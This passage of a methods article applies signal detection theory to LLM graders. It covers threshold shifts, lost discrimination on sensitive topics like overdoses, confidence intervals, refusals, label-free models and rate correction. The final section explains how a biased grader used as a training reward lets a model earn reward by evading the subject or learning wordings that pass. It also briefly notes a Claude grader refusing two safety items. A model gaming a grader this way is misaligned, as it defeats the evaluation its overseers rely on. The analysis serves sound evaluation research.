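| Topic reporter | −2.05 | 0 | 4.11 | 0 |

The topic reporter has the same b3 as grader A because it had no discrimination to lose. A tester should therefore check b1 before treating a b3 of zero as reassuring.

The coding of S also matters. If S were 1 for errors and 0 for correct replies, b2 would measure only the change in z(FA). It would still be 0.80 for grader A, but it would rise to 1.88 for grader B because it would combine the topic shift with the lost discrimination.

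*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a family of regressions for studying graders. Using only simulated data, it follows a fictional researcher who marks 100 answers from 1 to 10 and compares her marks with a grader's. By adding terms to the regression, she finds out whether the grader is stricter than she is, favours answers from its own model family or prefers long answers.

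None of these examples has a term for whether an item truly has the property, so the grader term measures strictness but does not measure discrimination. Adding S makes it possible to measure discrimination. The framework still helps explain disagreement. In one example, agreement between graders is below chance but rises substantially once the researcher removes each grader's average strictness.

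### Items, graders and source texts

When several graders judge the same replies, the regression can include separate values of b0 to b3 for each grader and an effect for each reply, since some replies are harder to judge than others. A hierarchical model, which Dubois and colleagues also describe, assumes that the graders' values come from a common distribution, so the estimates for graders with few verdicts also use data from the other graders. The tester should still report the individual values, because a loss of 0.5 in d′ for one grader and a gain of 0.5 for another average to zero.

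Item effects also change the scale of d′. If they have a standard deviation of 1, every coefficient grows by a factor of √2, and grader A's b1 becomes 2.38 instead of 1.68. The larger number measures how well the grader separates wrong from correct replies of equal difficulty, so it isn't comparable with a d′ calculated from the overall rates.

Replies that share a source text are not independent, and neither are the versions in a minimal pair. A simple remedy is to draw source texts at random with replacement, keep all the versions of each one together, refit the regression, and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the resulting estimates gives the confidence interval.

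Treating verdicts that share a source as independent can make an estimate look far too precise. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check answers to science questions against lists of ten points. The grader wrongly credited 10.4% of the points that were missing. If the roughly 800 verdicts on missing points were independent, the interval would be about 8.3% to 12.5%. Resampling the 13 questions gave 5.5% to 15.5%, the width expected from only about 140 independent verdicts.

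The same problem can make equally good systems look different. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks from 40 software repositories. They found at least one false difference in 18.8% of runs when the analysis treated the tasks as independent, and in 3.5% when it grouped them by repository.

Repeated runs on the same reply add even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that repeated verdicts on the same item were strongly correlated for every model and prompt it examined. Ten verdicts on each of 100 replies therefore provide less information than one verdict on each of 1,000 replies.

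If a cell has a yes rate of 0 or 1, the regression coefficients become infinite. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) used simulations to compare the two repairs described earlier. Adding 0.5 to every count suits a crossed test better than adjusting only the extreme rate, because it treats the four cells alike. The cells should also be the same size, because the repaired d′ depends on cell size.

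The tester also has to apply the correction to each resample, because a grader that caught 19 of 20 errors will have a perfect hit rate in about 36% of resamples, even though its original rate needed no correction. A Bayesian regression avoids infinite coefficients by giving each coefficient a prior distribution, but a prior centred on zero pulls b3 toward "no change", which matters when the test is small.

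### "No significant change" is not "no change"

Estimating a change in d′ takes more items than most testers would guess. If a rate p is measured on n items, the variance of z(p) is approximately p(1 − p)/(nφ²), where φ is the height of the normal curve at z(p). For grader A, this variance is 2.04/n for each of the two neutral rates, 4.47/n for the hit rate of .95 and 1.57/n for the false-alarm rate of .485. The change in d′ depends on all four rates, so its variance is the sum of these four variances, about 10.1/n.

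| Items per cell | 95% interval on the change in d′ (b3) | 95% interval on the topic shift (b2) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.62 | ±0.31 |
| 400 | ±0.31 | ±0.16 |
| 1,000 | ±0.20 | ±0.10 |

With 100 items per cell, or 400 in all, a tester who found no change at all in d′ could not rule out a loss of 0.6, more than a third of grader A's ability. Narrowing the interval to ±0.2 takes nearly 1,000 items per cell. (Minimal pairs can need fewer, because much of the variation in difficulty cancels within a pair.)

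The interval for the topic shift is half as wide. A test with 100 items per cell would almost certainly detect grader A's shift of 0.80, and it would detect grader B's discrimination loss of 1.07 about 90% of the time, but it would miss a loss of 0.5 about two times in three. With a small test, it is therefore easy to conclude that a sensitive topic changes only a grader's bias, even when it also changes the grader's discrimination.

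An equivalence test guards against this. Before seeing the data, the tester chooses the largest change in d′ that would not matter, perhaps 0.3. At a centred threshold, a loss of that size would cut the share of errors that grader A catches from 80% to about 75%. The tester tries to reject two hypotheses, that d′ fell by at least 0.3 and that it rose by at least 0.3. The test rejects both at the usual 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −0.3 and +0.3. With 100 items per cell, the interval is the estimate ±0.52, which is too wide to fit within those limits, so the test could never show equivalence. With 1,000 items per cell, it is ±0.17, and the test would show equivalence about 80% of the time if d′ had not changed.

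Dong and colleagues ran an equivalence test on the four models they had trained to act more readily, whose slopes (the counterpart of d′) had not changed significantly. For Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, the test showed that any change was within ±0.12. That is still a loose limit for Gemma, whose slope was only 0.36 to begin with. The test was inconclusive for the other two models, and the slope of one of them, Mistral 24B, had fallen by more than a quarter, from 0.59 to 0.42.

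Dubois and colleagues describe a Bayesian version, in which the whole interval has to fall within a "region of practical equivalence". They mention ±0.1 as a common choice for standardised effects. Using this margin for a change in d′ would require at least 3,900 items per cell, so a tester should choose a margin by its practical consequences rather than by convention.

### Verdicts that never arrive

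Some graders refuse to grade certain items, as one Claude grader did with two safety items. A refusal is neither a yes nor a no, and the tester should report how often refusals occur in each of the four cells. Dropping refusals is safe only if the missing verdicts would have resembled the rest.

Suppose a grader refuses to judge 10 of 100 wrong replies about overdoses and 10 of 100 correct ones. Of the remaining 90 in each group, it flags 85 wrong replies and 43 correct ones.

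| Treatment of the refusals | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | .94 | .48 | 1.65 | −0.77 |
| All count as yes | .95 | .53 | 1.57 | −0.86 |
| All count as no | .85 | .43 | 1.21 | −0.43 |
| Yes for wrong replies, no for correct ones | .95 | .43 | 1.82 | −0.73 |
| No for wrong replies, yes for correct ones | .85 | .53 | 0.96 | −0.56 |

Counting every refusal as yes, and then every one as no, gives the limits for the two rates and for c. The limits for d′ come from the last two rows, where the missing verdicts are all correct or all incorrect. With only 10% of the verdicts missing, d′ could lie anywhere from 0.96 to 1.82. If the software around the grader treats a refusal as a flag, the "all count as yes" row describes the system's actual performance.

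In Zhu's study, 30 of 210 answers had no usable set of verdicts. All 30 came from three questions, and for two of those questions no answer had a usable set. The grader's pass-or-fail decisions were right for 92.8% of the remaining answers, with a pass mark of five points out of ten. The figure fell to 85.2% if a missing verdict counted as a fail, and to 79.5% if it counted as a mistake.

### Can a tester do without labels?

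If nobody knows which replies contain errors but three graders have judged them all, a latent class model can estimate each grader's hit and false-alarm rates from the pattern of agreement alone. Lawrence DeCarlo developed a signal detection version of this model, in which each grader has their own d′ and criteria, and the true class of each item is an unobserved variable.

Three graders are needed because with only two, there are more unknowns than independent numbers to estimate them from. Three yes/no verdicts can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the share θ of replies with errors, three hit rates and three false-alarm rates. With two graders, there are five unknowns but only three independent numbers.

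The model assumes that the graders' mistakes are independent once the truth about a reply is fixed. Under that assumption, Ameur and colleagues show, the covariance between the verdicts of graders j and k is:

θ(1 − θ) × (H_j − FA_j) × (H_k − FA_k)

Under this model, graders that agree often must therefore be good at detecting the property, because the model allows no other source of agreement. Safety-trained graders break this assumption if they share an aversion. Three topic reporters like the one in the running example would fit the model perfectly. It would give each of them a d′ of 4.11 for detecting errors, even though its classes would correspond to topic rather than error. Analysing the overdose replies separately would not fully solve this, because the graders might all react to the same graphic details.

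*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption because language models share influences such as training texts, synthetic data and alignment procedures. Without that assumption, the data yield only a range of possible error rates. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine graders is equivalent to about two independent ones.

Medicine offers a check against known truth. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, reports data on three hearing tests given to 666 people, whose actual hearing a reference test had established. These are the published error rates converted to d′ and c:

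| Hearing test | d′, known truth | d′, no labels | c, known truth | c, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.13 | −0.09 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 1.83 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 1.76 | −0.39 | −0.39 |

The label-free model estimated the tests' discrimination at about three times its true value, though its estimates of their criteria were roughly right. Spencer explains that, under fairly general conditions, the model in effect constructs the hidden class that minimises the error rates.

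In a second example from the same paper, three survey questions asked graduates about a sensitive subject, bad grades. According to university records, 26.2% of those who had received a D or F denied it on the first question, but the label-free estimate of this rate was 2.1%. People who hide or forget a bad grade probably do so on all three questions, and the model treats consistent answers as accurate.

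Reliability statistics from educational testing also need no labels, but Zhu argues that they can't measure the judge separately from the answers it grades. One of them, KR-20, measures how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.5223 for Claude's verdicts and 0.5231 for the true labels. In simulations with a fixed error rate of 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. If the overdose replies were more alike in quality than the cooking replies, even a perfect grader would appear less reliable on overdose. Zhu's remedy is to calculate any such statistic on the true labels too, which requires having some labelled answers.

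A small random sample of human labels is usually a better basis for an estimate than a model of agreement between graders. Ameur and colleagues recommend giving every reply a known chance of human review. The estimate starts from a prediction based on the grader's verdict, then adds the prediction errors found in the reviewed replies, each divided by that reply's chance of review. It is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, provided the human reviewers are right, so it fails if they share the graders' aversion. In their simulations, making the graders' mistakes more dependent raised the average error of a label-free estimate from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. With human review of 10% of the items, the error stayed below 1 point.

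### Correcting a reported rate

Suppose 10% of replies really contain errors on both kinds of topic. Grader A reports .10 × .80 + .90 × .20, or 26%, on neutral topics and 53% on sensitive ones. If its hit and false-alarm rates are known, a formula from epidemiology recovers the true share:

true rate = (reported rate − FA) / (H − FA)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with rates estimated from a labelled calibration set. The result depends on where the calibration items come from. The margin in the table's last column is calculated for 100 wrong and 100 correct calibration replies on the same kind of topic, and does not include uncertainty in the reported rate.

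| Replies | Reported | Corrected with neutral-topic rates | Corrected with same-topic rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral topics, both graders | 26% | 10% | 10% ± 12 points |
| Sensitive topics, grader A | 53% | 55% | 10% ± 19 points |
| Sensitive topics, grader B | 86% | 110% | 10% ± 63 points |

Calibrating grader A on neutral topics makes its figure for sensitive topics slightly worse, while giving it the appearance of having been corrected. Ameur and colleagues derive the exact bias, which in this notation is:

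bias = [θ(H_s − H_n) + (1 − θ)(FA_s − FA_n)] / (H_n − FA_n)

The subscripts stand for sensitive and neutral. With θ at .10, the bias is (.015 + .257)/.60, or 45 points. Nearly all of it comes from the false-alarm rate, because most replies are correct.

This bias can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each make errors in 10% of their replies, but sensitive topics account for 10% of one model's replies and 50% of the other's. After correction with neutral-topic rates, grader A's estimates of their error rates would be 15% and 33%. In a partly simulated benchmark by Ameur and colleagues, applying a single correction to all four agents gave estimates that were off by as much as 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 runs. The cause there was the kind of task record each agent produced rather than the topic.

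*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains the wide margins in the last column. The formula divides by H − FA, so a small gap between the two rates magnifies any error in either. For grader B the gap is .10, and a 1-point error in the false-alarm rate moves the corrected figure by 9 points.

This problem has occurred in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labelled negative items for one catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue fell below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two experimental conditions separately, using 48 labelled rows for each. The correction reduced the difference between the conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

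The interval has to include the uncertainty from both the calibration and the test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows one way to do this for a grader that compared peer reviews of 82 papers. In each of 10,000 rounds, the analysis resampled the papers, drew new values for the grader's two accuracy rates and reapplied the formula. The analysis also had to assume that rates measured on pairs involving AI reviews held for pairs of human reviews. The same kind of assumption fails for grader A.

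More calibration items help, especially correct replies. With errors this rare, using about 190 correct replies and 10 wrong ones would narrow grader A's margin from 19 points to about 14. But that split would be poor for estimating d′, which requires many replies of both kinds.

If people can reliably label a random sample of real overdose replies, though, the grader may add little to the estimate. Labels for 200 such replies would alone estimate the 10% error rate to within 4.2 points. Combining them optimally with grader A's verdicts on thousands of other replies would only reduce this to 4.0. The correction makes more sense when labels are easy to get, as they are when the tester inserts the errors, or when one calibration can serve many evaluations. Any inserted errors must be as easy to spot as natural ones.

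### A shifted threshold and lost discrimination need different repairs

A topic-specific threshold can repair grader A's individual verdicts as well as its average. If the grader scores replies on a scale, raising the cut-off by 0.80 on sensitive topics restores the rates it has on neutral topics, and calibration from neutral topics is then valid on sensitive ones too. However, the system has to recognise the topic of each reply, and a misclassified overdose reply would get the wrong cut-off.

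Setting the threshold doesn't take many labels. With 25 wrong and 25 correct overdose replies, the estimate of grader A's criterion would have a margin of about ±0.5, which is precise enough to remove much of a shift of 0.80. Dong and colleagues found something similar for models deciding whether to act. Pushing five models' internal activity toward acting lowered balanced accuracy in 12 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark. When they chose the direction and strength using 50 labelled examples from each benchmark, only one combination got worse. On benchmarks with a fixed answer word, adding a constant to that word's score worked equally well in 19 of 20 cases.

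The shift can also be toward leniency. The graders in *Beyond Consensus* (2025) accepted more than 96% of valid feedback on students' programs but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. A regression fitted to a small set of human labels reduced the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback to 1.2 percentage points, half the error of the best voting scheme.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of the same judge does not always repair its errors. Ameur and colleagues point out that such voting moves the judge's accuracy on each kind of item further from one-half, raising it where it was above one-half and lowering it where it was below. For example, if a judge has a 60% chance of flagging a particular correct reply on each independent run, a majority of five runs will flag it 68% of the time.

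With enough labels, the tester can correct grader B's average rate, but no threshold will make its verdict on a single overdose reply reliable. The tester has to retrain the grader, replace it, give it better evidence such as a reference text, or send those replies to people. Retraining may help only on material like the training set. When Dong and colleagues trained four models on correct answers, accuracy rose by 17 to 24 points on new questions of the same kind, but the gain in discrimination did not carry over to other benchmarks.

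### When the grader supplies a training reward

The difference between the two faults matters more when another model learns from the verdicts. Suppose the model gets a reward of 1 when the grader finds no error in its reply and 0 otherwise. These are the average rewards:

| Replies | Correct reply | Wrong reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral topics, both graders | .80 | .20 | .60 |
| Sensitive topics, grader A | .52 | .05 | .47 |
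| Sensitive topics, grader B | .15 | .05 | .10 |

Grader A still rewards accurate replies about overdose, but it also rewards avoiding the subject. If it treats an evasive reply like a correct cooking reply, then suggesting the user ask a pharmacist earns .80 on average, while a correct overdose reply earns .52. Many training methods compare several replies to the same request, which cancels a penalty that falls on all of them equally, but not one that falls only on the replies that discuss the overdose.

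A topic-specific threshold would remove this incentive, because it restores the .80 for correct overdose replies and the .20 for wrong ones. Correcting the average error rate would leave the incentive in place, because the model learns from individual verdicts.

With grader B, the tester could also raise the threshold until correct overdose replies earned .80, but wrong ones would then earn .59. Distinguishing that .21 difference from noise as clearly as the .60 difference on neutral topics would take about ten times as many replies. Much of the noise is also not random. At temperature zero it comes mostly from differences between replies, so the model can learn which wordings pass, and for grader B those wordings have little to do with correctness.
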